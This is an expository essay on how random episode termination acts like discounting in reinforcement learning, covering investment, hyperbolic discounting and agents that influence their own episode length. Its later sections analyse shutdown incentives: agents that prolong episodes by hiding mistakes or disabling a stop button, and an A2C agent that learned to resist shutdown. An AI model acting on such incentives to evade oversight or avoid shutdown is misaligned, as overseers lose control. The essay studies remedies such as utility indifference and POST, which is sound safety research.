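Outside machine learning, a constant hazard can describe the wait for an event that requires a response. Andrews and Vladimirsky consider an idle ambulance that can drive to a better position before the first emergency call, but cannot respond until it gets there. Suppose the drive takes 5 minutes and cuts the average response time from 10 minutes to 6. If calls come once every ten minutes on average, the risk of a call during the drive adds about 1.1 minutes to the expected wait, less than the 4 minutes saved, so the ambulance should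 move. Because the hazard is constant, the calculation is the same however long the ambulance has been parked. It would do better to stay only if calls came about once a minute or more often.

### Tasks that pay only on completion

The tool keeps producing reward for as long as the episode lasts. Many other tasks give the agent a single reward for success, for example when a program passes its tests or a robot reaches a target. In these tasks, investment means preparation, such as reading the documentation or checking a plan, which delays completion but makes success more likely.

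If k steps of preparation raise the probability of success from s₀ to s₁, and the episode ends with probability p after each step, then preparation is worthwhile when

s₁qᵏ > s₀.

For k steps of preparation to be worthwhile, the success rate has to rise by a factor of at least 1/qᵏ, where q is the probability that the episode survives each step. With a 2% hazard and ten steps of preparation, qᵏ is 0.82, so a success rate of 0.50 has to rise above 0.61. The length of the task itself doesn't affect the required increase, because the agent has to survive the task with or without preparation. Since no success rate can exceed 1, an agent that already succeeds more than 82% of the time at this hazard should never spend ten steps preparing, and one that succeeds half the time should spend at most 34, even if preparation guarantees success.

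Suppose a task takes 20 steps and every episode lasts exactly 50, the average length under a 2% hazard. The agent can spend ten steps preparing and still finish in time, so preparation is worthwhile even if it only raises the chance that a completed attempt succeeds from 0.50 to 0.51. With a random end, preparation must raise that chance to about 0.61. At equal average length, the random end therefore discourages this investment, the reverse of the result for the tool. The results differ because a tool-builder keeps earning extra income throughout a 200-step episode, while an agent with a 20-step task gains nothing from the steps after 50. Long episodes therefore can't make up for those that end too soon. If the task took 45 steps, the fixed limit would discourage preparation more than the random end, because the agent could no longer finish by step 50.

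Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar distinction for discounting. They train agents on a reward given at the end of an episode if the agent has met a stated goal. Discounting doesn't change how policies rank when all episodes have the same length, because it shrinks the reward for every success by the same amount. If episodes can finish early, it favours policies that succeed sooner, even if they succeed less often.

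Waiting can also be an investment. In another of Pardo and colleagues' environments, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue advances the car half the time. Overtaking advances it 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. With a fixed limit, the best choice depends on the distance and the time left, and agents with a clock learned to adjust to both. With a constant hazard, and assuming that an overtaking car stays where it is if it neither advances nor collides, the same choice is best at every place in the queue. Staying is better if the hazard is below one in seven, and overtaking is better above that.

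The closest experimental evidence concerns discounting rather than random stops. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to carry out multi-step requests, such as moving one alarm and disabling the others, in simulated phone-style apps. One version of the training multiplied the credit an action received from a later reward by 0.95 for each turn between them, where a turn is one round of calling a tool and reading the result. Each additional turn therefore reduced the credit earlier actions received from later rewards by 5%, which Ma and colleagues call a "length tax". In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit more than 90% of the time.

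The agents learned to take fewer turns, and completed fewer tasks. Removing the discount raised the share of tasks completed from 68% to 72% for the smallest model, from 68% to 78% for the middle one and from 65% to 79% for the largest. For the middle model, the results by difficulty were:

| Tasks | Turns, no discount | Turns, discount of 0.95 | Success, no discount | Success, discount of 0.95 |
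|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95% | 89% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 79% | 65% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19% | 10% |

Ma and colleagues say that success on easy tasks hardly changed. That fits the smallest model, but this one lost almost 7 points. Still, success fell more on medium and hard tasks, as the break-even rule would predict, because those tasks need more turns and cutting turns therefore does more harm. At a discount of 0.95, ten extra turns have to raise the success rate from 0.50 to 0.84 to break even.

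The experiment is imperfect evidence about random endings. The discount applied to only one of the two parts of the training signal, each result averages three training runs, and the runs with discounting varied widely. Ma and colleagues also tested the agents in episodes that didn't stop at random, where rushing had no benefit. If each test episode had carried a 5% chance of ending after every turn, some of the shortcuts might have been right.

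### Resources that compound

An agent might use money, computing power or copies of itself to acquire more of the same, and convert the total into reward only later. Suppose its resources grow by a fraction r on each step that they stay invested, and that it can cash them in once, for a reward equal to their size. If the episode ends before it cashes them in, the agent gets nothing.

Waiting one more step multiplies the amount by 1 + r and multiplies the chance of collecting it by q. Waiting therefore raises the expected reward when (1 + r)q > 1, or

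r > p/(1 − p).

For a 5% hazard, the threshold is 5.26% growth per step. Below it, the agent should cash in immediately, while above it, waiting is better however long the agent has already waited. At 10% growth, each step of waiting raises the expected reward by 4.5%. An agent that starts with 1 unit and waits 100 steps has an expected reward of 82, from a 0.6% chance of about 13,800 and a 99.4% chance of nothing.

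In this case there is no best waiting time, because waiting longer always has a higher expected value. But an agent that waits forever never collects anything. The objective therefore no longer identifies an optimal policy, which is the failure noted earlier for rewards that grow without limit. When growth is fast, a small hazard doesn't give the agent a reason to stop accumulating and spend, even though it could lose everything at any time.

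If an episode is known to end at 20 steps, the agent should wait until the last step to cash in at any positive growth rate. A 5% chance of ending at each step gives the same average length, but makes waiting worthwhile only if growth is fast enough to offset the risk. At 5% growth, the agent should wait and collect 2.5 units under the fixed end, but cash in at once for 1 unit under the random end. At 10% growth, the fixed end limits the wait to 19 steps and the reward to 6.1 units, while under the random end the agent should keep waiting indefinitely.

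Real environments usually prevent this. If there is a time limit as well as a hazard, the agent gains by waiting only until the limit, so its expected reward is finite. Growth also tends to slow as resources run out. If growth starts near 10% per step and falls linearly to zero at 1,000 units, the agent should stop when growth drops to p/(1 − p). This happens at about 900 units for a 1% hazard and 470 for a 5% hazard, while with a 10% hazard the agent should not invest at all. A higher hazard therefore has the usual effect of reducing accumulation.

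The bee model shows what can happen without that slowdown. In Mitesser and colleagues' figures, a colony that raises only workers grows by 10% a day, and the model places no limit on how many eggs the queen can lay. If the season had no fixed end but a constant 2% chance of stopping each day, it would last 50 days on average, and a colony that maximised its expected number of offspring would never switch to reproduction. Mitesser and colleagues mention slowing colony growth as one possible reason that real colonies often switch gradually.

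A finite goal also limits how long investment is worthwhile. *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) analyses an online game in which a player earns cookies and can spend them on items that produce more cookies per second. The paper proves that the fastest way to reach a target number of cookies is to have a buying phase followed by a waiting phase. In the buying phase, the player should buy each item as soon as they can afford it, because any delay loses the cookies it would have produced. The player should stop buying once production is high enough that waiting would reach the target sooner than buying another item.

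Suppose the target is 1,000 cookies, production starts at 1 per second, and each item costs 100 cookies and raises production by 1 per second. Reaching the target takes 1,000 seconds if the player buys nothing and 383 seconds if the player buys eight items and then waits. Buying a ninth item doesn't change the time, and buying a tenth increases it.

Demaine and colleagues' model has no random ending, but adding a constant probability of stopping each second does not change the best strategy. The chance of reaching the target then depends only on how long it takes, so the fastest plan is also the most likely to succeed. With a hazard of 0.1% per second, a player who buys eight items reaches the target 68% of the time, compared with 37% for a player who buys none. A higher hazard lowers both percentages but does not change the best number of purchases. When acquiring resources is the quickest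 way to finish a task, a constant chance of ending gives the agent no reason to acquire less.

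## When the chance of ending is unknown or changes with time

A machine's hazard can rise with age as parts wear out, or fall if hidden defects mostly show up early. The designer may also not know the hazard. In these cases, as with the robot that had start-up faults, no single discount factor fits, and the best action can depend on how long the episode has already run.

### Any distribution of episode lengths

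Only the last step of the survival-weighting proof used a constant hazard, when it wrote the chance of reaching step t as qᵗ. Let S(t) stand for that chance under any distribution of lengths. As long as the agent's actions have no effect on the length, the expected total is

E[r₀] + S(1)E[r₁] + S(2)E[r₂] + …

Mandal and colleagues prove this for every distribution with a finite mean. Conversely, they prove that any discount weights that start at 1, never rise and have a finite sum are the survival function of some random episode length. The chance that an episode ends at a particular length is the drop in the weights at that point.

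In the tool problem, the break-even gain becomes the average number of steps spent building divided by the average number left for using the tool. Suppose every episode length from 1 to 39 steps is equally likely, which gives a mean of 20. The chance that an episode lasts more than t steps is then (39 − t)/39, so a 15-step set-up leaves an average of (24 + 23 + … + 1)/39, or 7.7, steps for using the tool. The other 12.3 steps are spent building, so the break-even gain is 12.3/7.7, or 1.6.

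| Episode length (mean 20) | Average use of a 15-step tool | Break-even gain, k = 15 | Break-even gain, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 5 | 3 | never worthwhile |
| Uniform, 1 to 39 steps | 7.7 | 1.6 | 16.3 |
| Constant 5% hazard | 9.3 | 1.16 | 3.66 |

The gain needed under any distribution with a mean of 20 is at most the gain needed with a fixed end, again because an episode that stops during the set-up counts as zero steps of use, not as a negative number.

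The uniform distribution has a rising hazard. The chance of ending is 1 in 39 after the first step, 1 in 20 after the twentieth, and 1 after the thirty-ninth. An investment that makes sense early on can therefore be a mistake later, even though the agent never learns exactly when the episode will stop. An agent that starts building the 15-step tool with a gain of 2 on the first step averages 23.1, compared with 20 for ordinary work. On the fifth step, an agent without the tool can expect 18 from either option, and from the sixth step on it should keep working.

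The best policy therefore depends on the time step as well as the state. The one-step equation for values still works, but its discount factor becomes S(t + 1)/S(t), which changes from step to step. For the uniform distribution, it is 38/39 on the first step, 19/20 on the twentieth and 0 on the last.

### Learning the distribution from experience

Mandal and colleagues turn this equation into a learning algorithm that keeps a separate table of action values for each step, up to the point where little weight remains. They measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses over training compared with an optimal policy.

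Their guarantees depend heavily on how common very long episodes are. With a constant hazard, the bound on total regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving the bound on average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes. If the chance of an episode lasting at least h steps is 1/h², the bound on total regret grows as T^(2/3), and the same halving takes eight times as many.

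The algorithm can also start without knowing the distribution of episode lengths. It divides training into blocks of episodes, each twice as long as the one before, and re-estimates the survival function from the observed lengths at the end of each block. With a constant hazard, the bound keeps the same form up to logarithmic factors. In the 1/h² case, it weakens to T^(3/4), so halving the average loss takes sixteen times as many episodes. This is unsurprising, since much of the weight then lies in long episodes, which the algorithm seldom observes.

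Mandal and colleagues seem to be wrong that the guarantees carry over to a stricter measure of regret, which compares the agent with a policy that is optimal for each episode's actual length. Suppose that episodes last one step or two, with equal probability, and that the agent can take a reward of 0.4 immediately or wait for a reward of 1 on the second step. A policy chosen with the length known would take 0.4 in short episodes and 1 in long ones, for an average of 0.7. When the length is unknown, the best policy is to wait every time, for an average of 0.5. No amount of training removes the difference of 0.2. The problem doesn't affect the equivalence between survival and discounting, or the guarantees measured against the best policy chosen without knowing the length.

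Mandal and colleagues also ran a small test in which a simulated taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. With a constant hazard and a mean length of 20 steps, their algorithm had lower regret than versions of an established algorithm that assumed fixed lengths of 10, 20 or 30, so assuming the correct mean was not enough to match it. Under the heavy-tailed distributions, the new algorithm only matched the best of the fixed-length versions. Each trial lasted 100 episodes, so the test measures how quickly the algorithms learned rather than how good their final policies were.

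### A hazard that is constant but unknown

Suppose half of all episodes have a 1% hazard per step and half have a 20% hazard, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. The average hazard at the start is 10.5%. After ten steps, about 90% of the safer episodes are still running but only 11% of the dangerous ones, so an agent still running is probably in a safer episode. The average hazard among the remaining episodes is now 3%, although the hazard within each episode hasn't changed.

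Peter Sozou worked out an elegant case of this in 1998, which Fedus and colleagues reproduce in their paper. Let the hazard be a continuous rate λ, so that the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). The environment draws λ afresh for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean κ (kappa), whose density is (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). This makes low hazards more likely than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible hazards gives

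S(t) = ∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) ∫ e^(−λ(1/κ + t)) dλ,

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. The last integral equals 1/(1/κ + t), so

S(t) = 1/(1 + κt).

This is hyperbolic discounting. The discount factor falls quickly at first and then much more slowly than any exponential. With κ = 0.05, the chance of surviving 15 steps is 57%, compared with 47% for a known hazard rate of 0.05. The chances of surviving 100 steps are 17% and 0.7%.

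An agent that has survived τ steps can update its estimate with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the original density by the chance of surviving that long at each hazard. The product is proportional to e^(−λ(1/κ + τ)), which is another exponential distribution, with mean

κ/(1 + κτ).

With κ = 0.05, the expected hazard is 0.05/2, or 0.025, after 20 steps and 0.005 after 180 steps, so the agent has more reason to invest the longer the episode has lasted. Suppose the agent gets one chance to give up some reward now for a single reward 15 steps later. At the start of the episode, the later reward has to be at least 1.75 times the reward given up. This minimum falls to 1.38 times after 20 steps and 1.08 times after 180 steps.

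An agent doesn't need explicit beliefs about hazards to behave this way. If training draws a new hazard for every episode and the agent can observe the elapsed time, the policy that earns the most on average is the one a Bayesian would choose. If every episode has the same hazard and only the designer doesn't know it, surviving longer is not evidence of a lower hazard, and the agent should discount exponentially at the true rate.

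In the hyperbolic case, the mean episode length, 1 + 1/(1 + κ) + 1/(1 + 2κ) + …, is infinite, because a few episodes have hazards so close to zero that they raise the mean without limit. In the tool problem, working and building would both have infinite expected totals. Mandal and colleagues exclude this discount function for that reason, and Fedus and colleagues consider only problems in which the totals stay finite.

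### Why surviving does not reverse a plan

Psychologists and economists usually treat hyperbolic discounting as a source of inconsistency. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. If that person takes the smaller sum when day 365 arrives, they have reversed their earlier choice.

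A Bayesian agent with a hyperbolic survival function doesn't do this. Suppose κ = 0.05 and the agent can collect 10 at step 20 or 14 at step 30. At the start, the first option is worth 10/2 = 5 and the second is worth 14/2.5 = 5.6, so it plans to wait for the 14. At step 20, the comparison depends on how the agent discounts the remaining ten steps:

- If it applies the original κ of 0.05 again, the 14 is worth 14/1.5 = 9.3, and it takes the 10 after all.
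- If it uses the updated value of 0.025, the 14 is worth 14/1.25 = 11.2, and it waits as planned.

The updated values, 10 and 11.2, are twice the original 5 and 5.6. Surviving τ steps divides the weight of every remaining reward by S(τ), so the order of plans stays the same, as it does under a constant or rising hazard. Inconsistency comes from restarting the discount function at every step, as though the agent had learned nothing by surviving.

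*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) draws the same distinction more generally. Weights that depend on the agent's age always produce consistent plans, even if they aren't exponential, but an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can keep changing its plan. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward on step n is (n − 1)/n. An agent that looks two steps ahead always expects a slightly larger reward on the next step than on the current one, so it postpones forever and receives nothing.

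Hutter also defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of next steps that carry half of the remaining weight. This horizon shrinks as a fixed end approaches, stays constant under exponential discounting, and equals the agent's age when step n has weight 1/(n(n + 1)).

A consistent plan can still include a change of behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) simulated an agent that receives a steady income and can spend it for immediate reward or put it in an account that pays interest. The hazard was constant but unknown. Under the computed policy, the agent spent its income early in the episode and switched to investing after surviving for a while, unless the account was already full. With exponential discounting, the agent did not switch over time. Schultheis and colleagues call the switch a "preference reversal",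 which is a little misleading, since the agent planned from the start to spend now and invest later if the episode was still running.

### The Pathworld experiment

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in an environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, so path 3 gives a reward of 3 after nine steps. The agent trains without any hazard but discounts rewards hyperbolically. In the test, rewards are not discounted, and the environment draws a hidden hazard for each episode from Sozou's exponential distribution with κ = 0.05.

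Ordinary learning algorithms depend on a single discount factor, so Fedus and colleagues had to approximate hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic survival function is an average of exponential ones, so the hyperbolic value of an action is the same average of its values under different discount factors. Their agent learns values for several discount factors at once and approximates this average with a weighted sum.

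The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated values of the paths. The last two columns come from the exact discount formulas rather than from the trained agents.

| Discounting | Error | Path it favours | True average reward of that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 | 4 or 5 | 2.22 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.1 | 0.493 | 3 | 2.07 |
| γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 |
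| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.025 | 0.814 | 6 | 2.14 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 1.281 | 2 | 1.67 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 3 | 2.07 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.253 | 2 | 1.67 |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 7 | 2.03 |
| γ = 0.75 | 2.809 | 1 | 0.95 |

With the correct prior, the agent's estimates were almost exact. Fedus and colleagues also conclude that a hyperbolic agent with the wrong κ is more reliable than an exponential one. The figures support this only in part, because the exponential agent with γ = 0.975 had a smaller error than a hyperbolic agent whose κ was too low by a factor of two, and it also picks one of the two best paths. However, if only paths 2 and 8 were available, it would favour path 2, although path 8 has a higher true average (1.90 compared with 1.67).

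The hyperbolic agent's advantage nearly disappeared when the hazard came from a different distribution. With hazards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, which kept the mean the same, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

Pathworld also shows that uncertainty about the hazard can favor longer investments. If every episode had a known hazard rate of 0.05, path i would be worth i × e^(−0.05i²), and path 3 would be best at 1.91, ahead of path 4 at 1.80. When the hazard is uncertain but has the same mean, path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²), so paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22, ahead of path 3 at 2.07. The best choice moves from a nine-step wait to one of 16 or 25 steps, so an agent that treated the average hazard as certain would invest too little.

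Fedus and colleagues then tested their method on Atari video games by adding it to Rainbow, a strong existing agent. The new agent outperformed Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. Another version, which learned values for the same range of discount factors but acted on only one of them, did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to have come from the extra learning task rather than from hyperbolic choices. This is plausible because Atari games have no hidden hazard that varies between episodes, so there is no theoretical reason to expect hyperbolic choices to help.

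The method would have another problem in longer tasks. Schultheis and colleagues point out that its values and policy don't change with elapsed time. An agent that used it for a series of decisions would restart its discounting at each one, and could abandon plans in the way described above. This problem can't arise in Pathworld because the agent decides only once.

### Equal hazards and unequal lengths

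Episodes last longer on average under an uncertain hazard than under a known hazard with the same mean, because a fall in the hazard lengthens an episode by more than an equal rise shortens it. Suppose hazards of 2.5% and 7.5% are equally likely, for an average of 5%. Episodes last 40 steps on average at the lower hazard and 13.3 at the higher one, so the overall mean is 26.7 steps, compared with 20 at a known hazard of 5%. These longer episodes account for part of the extra reason to invest when the hazard is uncertain.

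A prior with a finite mean episode length makes it possible to separate the two effects in the tool problem. Schultheis and colleagues use gamma priors, which include Sozou's exponential prior, and show when the expected total is finite. One gamma prior has a mean hazard rate of 0.05 and the survival function 1/(1 + t/40)². It puts less weight on hazards near zero than Sozou's prior does, so the mean length is only 40.5 steps.

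| Ending | Mean length (steps) | Break-even gain, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard rate of 0.05 | 20.5 | 1.12 |
| Uncertain hazard rate with mean 0.05 | 40.5 | 0.38 |
| Known hazard with the same mean length | 40.5 | 0.45 |

Most of the fall from 1.12 to 0.38 comes from the longer episodes. When mean episode length is held equal, uncertainty accounts only for the drop from 0.45 to 0.38.

These figures compare building at once with never building. Under a falling hazard, waiting can be better than either. With a gain of 0.5 and the uncertain hazard from the table, an agent that only works averages 40.5, one that starts building immediately averages 44.0, and one that works for 27 steps and then builds averages 45.9. The agent that waits earns ordinary income in the episodes that end early, and in the rest it starts building when the expected hazard is lower. Waiting can't be better under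 a constant hazard, where a tool that is worth building is worth building immediately.

### Limits that the agent can see

A designer can draw a random limit and tell the agent what it is. For example, the designer can state a language model's token budget in the prompt or enforce it without warning. Once the agent knows the limit, the end of the episode is fixed, and the limit varies only between episodes. The survival function no longer describes the agent's situation, because the agent knows at every step whether a later reward falls before the limit.

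The rule for a fixed end then applies to each episode separately. With a limit of L steps, the tool is worth building if L > k(1 + g)/g. For a 15-step set-up and a gain of 2, the agent should build only in episodes of 23 steps or more. The following figures assume limits spread evenly from 1 to 39 steps:

| Gain | Share of episodes in which the agent starts building (hidden limit) | Share (known limit) | Average total (hidden) | Average total (known) |
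|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 23% | 20 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 54% | 38.5 | 42.1 |

Telling the agent the limit never lowers its best average total, because it could always ignore the information. But knowing the limit can make investment either more or less common. With a gain of 1, an agent that doesn't know the limit should never build, while one that does should build in the longest quarter or so of episodes. With a gain of 2 or 4, knowing the limit makes investment less common, because the agent doesn't build tools it would have no time to use. Someone who watched an agent that knows the limit only in short episodes would never see it invest.

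An episode's limit is hidden from the agent only if nothing the agent observes varies with it. If the designer doesn't tell a robot the limit but charges its battery more before long episodes, training can produce a policy that builds when the battery is full and works when it is low.

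## When the agent can influence how long the episode lasts

Unlike a discount factor, which is fixed in the agent's objective, the probability that an episode ends can depend on the agent's actions. A robot can prolong an episode by stopping to cool its motor, and a chatbot can do so by keeping the user talking. The proof that a constant hazard acts as a discount factor assumes the agent has no such influence. When it does, random termination still discourages investments that are slow to produce reward, but it also gives the agent a reason to invest in making the episode longer or, in some tasks, shorter.

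### What a lower hazard is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step under a 5% hazard, so its episodes last 20 steps on average. It can also stop work for n steps to do maintenance, which lowers the hazard to 4% for the rest of the episode. From then on, the episode lasts another 25 steps on average. The agent benefits only if the episode survives the maintenance, during which the hazard is still 5%, so its expected total is

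0.95ⁿ × 25.

Four steps of maintenance give an expected return of 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from working throughout, but five steps give 19.3. Cutting the hazard from 5% to 4% is therefore worth up to four unrewarded steps.

In an endless run with γ = 0.95, the same four steps would only reduce the return, from 20 to 16.3, because there is no ending to postpone. The two objectives give every policy the same value while the hazard stays at 5%, but the values can differ if an action changes the hazard.

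In general, taking n steps without reward to reduce the hazard from p to p′ is worthwhile if qⁿ > p′/p, where q = 1 − p. This is the rule for building a tool, with p/p′ in place of 1 + g, so cutting the hazard by a fifth is as good as building a tool that raises the reward per step by a quarter. The size of the reward doesn't matter, as long as it is positive.

| Hazard before | Hazard after | Mean length before | Mean length after | Most unpaid steps worth spending |
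|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 5 | 6.25 | 1 (breaks even) |
| 5% | 4% | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 100 | 125 | 22 |

An agent that already has a low risk of termination should be willing to spend more steps on maintenance for the same proportional cut in that risk, because it is likely to survive the maintenance and has longer to benefit from it.

A lower hazard can also make other investments worthwhile. For a tool with a set-up length of 15, the break-even gain is 1.16 at a 5% hazard and 0.84 at 4%, so a tool that doubles income (a gain of 1) is worthwhile at 4% but not at 5%.

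| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Only work | 20 |
| Build the tool | 18.5 |
| Do four steps of maintenance, then work | 20.4 |
| Do four steps of maintenance, then build the tool | 22.1 |

A 5% hazard is not enough to discourage investment in the tool if the agent can reduce the hazard first. A designer who tested only the first two policies would conclude the opposite.

If maintenance removes the hazard completely, an undiscounted objective sets no limit on how many steps the agent should be willing to spend on it, because an endless episode with a reward of 1 per step has an infinite total. A discount factor below 1 makes that total finite and so restores the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a 5% hazard per step, removing the hazard is worth up to 29 steps without reward, even though 77% of episodes would end before the agent finished. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only two. Stronger discounting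 weakens the incentive to prolong an episode because it reduces the value of the later rewards that survival makes possible.

### When a shorter episode is better

These incentives reverse if rewards are negative. An agent that loses 1 on every step has an expected total of −20 under a 5% hazard and −25 under a 4% hazard. It should give up some reward to raise the hazard, or end the episode immediately if it can. Ending the episode yields 0 future reward, so continuing is worthwhile only if the expected future reward is positive.

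When the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best, even if all the rewards are positive. The subtraction lowers the value of a policy more the longer its episodes last, whereas it would lower every policy's value equally if the agent couldn't affect the ending. The machine from the earlier example earns 1 per step on its careful setting, with a 5% hazard, and 1.2 on its fast setting, with a 10% hazard. The expected totals are 20 and 12, so the careful setting is better. Subtracting 0.9 from every reward changes the totals to 2 and 3, which makes the fast setting better. Similarly, a designer who adds a small time penalty to make a robot hurry may also make it less careful about breaking down.

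Some researchers want to use this reversal for safety. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) credit Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) and Goldstein and Robinson (2025) with the idea of making shutdown an agent's goal and useful work its means of achieving it. They object that such an agent might misbehave to get itself shut down, or do serious harm to prevent anyone from turning it back on.

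### Models of endings that depend on behaviour

Transition-based discounting, which Martha White proposed in 2017, replaces the single discount factor with a function γ(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state. The function can be 0 for a transition that ends the episode and close to 1 for an ordinary one. If the hazard depends on the state and action, the designer can set the function to one minus that hazard. The value equation is otherwise unchanged:

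V(s) = average of [r + γ(s, a, s′)V(s′)].

For the machine, staying on the careful setting has a value of 20. Using the fast setting for one step and then returning to the careful one has a value of 1.2 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.2. The algorithm therefore correctly rejects the switch, whereas one that applies a single γ of 0.95 to both settings would accept it.

Many algorithms don't solve this equation but instead estimate a gradient, the rate at which the expected return changes as they adjust the policy slightly. Ribera Borrell and colleagues derive gradient formulas for episodes whose length depends on the policy. Their earlier result, that the expected total is the mean length m multiplied by the average reward per step r̄, shows what has to enter the calculation. By the product rule,

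change in total = m × (change in r̄) + r̄ × (change in m).

Suppose the machine uses the fast setting on a fraction x of steps, chosen at random. Its average reward per step is 1 + 0.2x and its mean episode length is 20/(1 + x). At x = 0, the first term is 20 × 0.2 = 4 and the second is 1 × (−20) = −20, so the total reward changes at a rate of −16. An algorithm that maximised average reward per step would use only the first term, so it would learn to choose the fast setting all the time.

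Both models have trouble with a human supervisor who puts up with one mistake but not with ten. The chance of ending then depends on the history of the episode as well as the current step. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with a hidden cost for each action in each state. The costs add up to a running total C, and the chance that the episode ends at a given step is

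ρ(C − b) = 1/(1 + e^(b − C)),

where b sets the hazard for an agent with no accumulated cost. This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near 1. With b = 4, the hazard is 1.8% at zero cost, 12% at a cost of 2 and 50% at a cost of 4.

If costs never accumulate, the episode has a constant chance, ρ(−b), of ending at each step. Tennenholtz and colleagues give ρ(−b) as the discount factor in this case, but this looks like a slip. The discount factor should be the chance of continuing, 1 − ρ(−b), which is 0.982 for b = 4.

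In this model, early good behaviour is an instrumental investment in a longer episode. With b = 4 and no time limit, an agent that never incurs a cost has a mean episode length of 55.6 steps. A single cost of 1 on the first step raises the hazard to 4.7% per step for the rest of the episode and cuts the mean length to 21.1. An agent earning 1 per step should therefore refuse an action with that cost unless it yields more than 34.5 in extra reward. Under a time limit, the agent would lose no future reward by taking the same action on the last step.

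The agent has to learn the costs only from whether the episode ends at each step. A step without an ending suggests that the total is still low. The learning method finds the costs that make the observed pattern of endings most likely, adds the running total to the agent's state, and uses 1 − ρ(C − b) as a discount factor that changes from step to step. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The bound also grows with the maximum episode length raised to the power 4.25, so it is weak for long tasks. It is weaker still if the hazard gets close to 0 or 1, where one more mistake hardly changes the chance of ending.

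They tested a practical version in a driving game on an endless five-lane road. The agent earned reward by overtaking, and coins on the road represented things that an imaginary passenger disliked. Collecting coins didn't affect the reward but made the episode more likely to end. The new method scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for a standard method that ignored the cause of endings and 5.9 for one that added a fixed penalty to each ending. That is 47% higher than the best standard result, although the paper describes it as double. Without the changing discount factor, the new method's score fell to 6.9.

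In a second test, five people marked the points at which they would have stopped a drive because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these examples then determined when episodes ended. The new method scored 8.3, compared with 7.4 for the best standard method. A version that also penalised estimated costs on every step scored 11.8.

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true of the agent's return, but whether it suits the passenger depends on which actions are available. In the driving game, the agent could lower the hazard only by behaving as the passenger wanted. An agent that could hide its mistakes or disable the stop button could gain the same extra steps by doing so, and under the same equations its best choice would be whichever method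 gave up less reward.

### Taking away the incentive to prolong an episode

One response is to compensate the agent for the reward it loses when an episode ends. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.95 and receives a reward of 1 per step, so an endless run has a return of 20. If the designer adds a reward of 20 in place of the lost future whenever the episode ends, the agent's return is 20 whatever the hazard, and it gains nothing from maintenance that reduces the hazard. Researchers call this approach utility indifference. Thornley and colleagues note a known drawback of the approach. The agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no reason to keep its off switch working.

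Utility indifference also removes the restraint that random termination places on other investments. For a tool that takes 15 steps to build, with γ = 0.99 and a 5% hazard, the break-even gain is 1.51. If the agent receives a reward at every ending equal to the full value of the future it loses, including the future use of a half-built tool, the break-even gain falls to 0.16, the same as with no hazard.

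Another approach changes the learning algorithm so that interruptions don't affect what the agent learns. Thornley and colleagues describe a test by Leike and others in a small grid environment, where an agent trained with Rainbow learned to allow shutdown while one trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, learned to resist it. So the incentive to avoid an ending can depend on the training method as well as the reward.

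Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. The central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the complete course of one episode. An agent prefers one trajectory to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose an agent can collect one or two coins in a four-step episode, or three coins in an eight-step one. A POST agent never collects only one coin, but it chooses at random between two coins in the short episode and three in the long one.

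An agent that was exactly indifferent between the two lengths would choose the long episode if it contained a fourth coin, whereas a POST agent would still choose at random. Thornley and colleagues point out that no agent with such preferences can be maximising an expected total, so the proposal abandons the kind of objective that makes longer episodes valuable.

Real agents rarely know how long an episode will last, so they choose between gambles over possible lengths. Thornley argues that a POST agent will never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another, a property he calls neutrality. He compares an agent without this property to someone who freely lets a coin toss decide between two outcomes and then pays to bias the coin, when they could have chosen the favoured outcome directly for free. Training seems likely to remove such wasteful behaviour, though Thornley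 and colleagues describe the full argument as "somewhat speculative".

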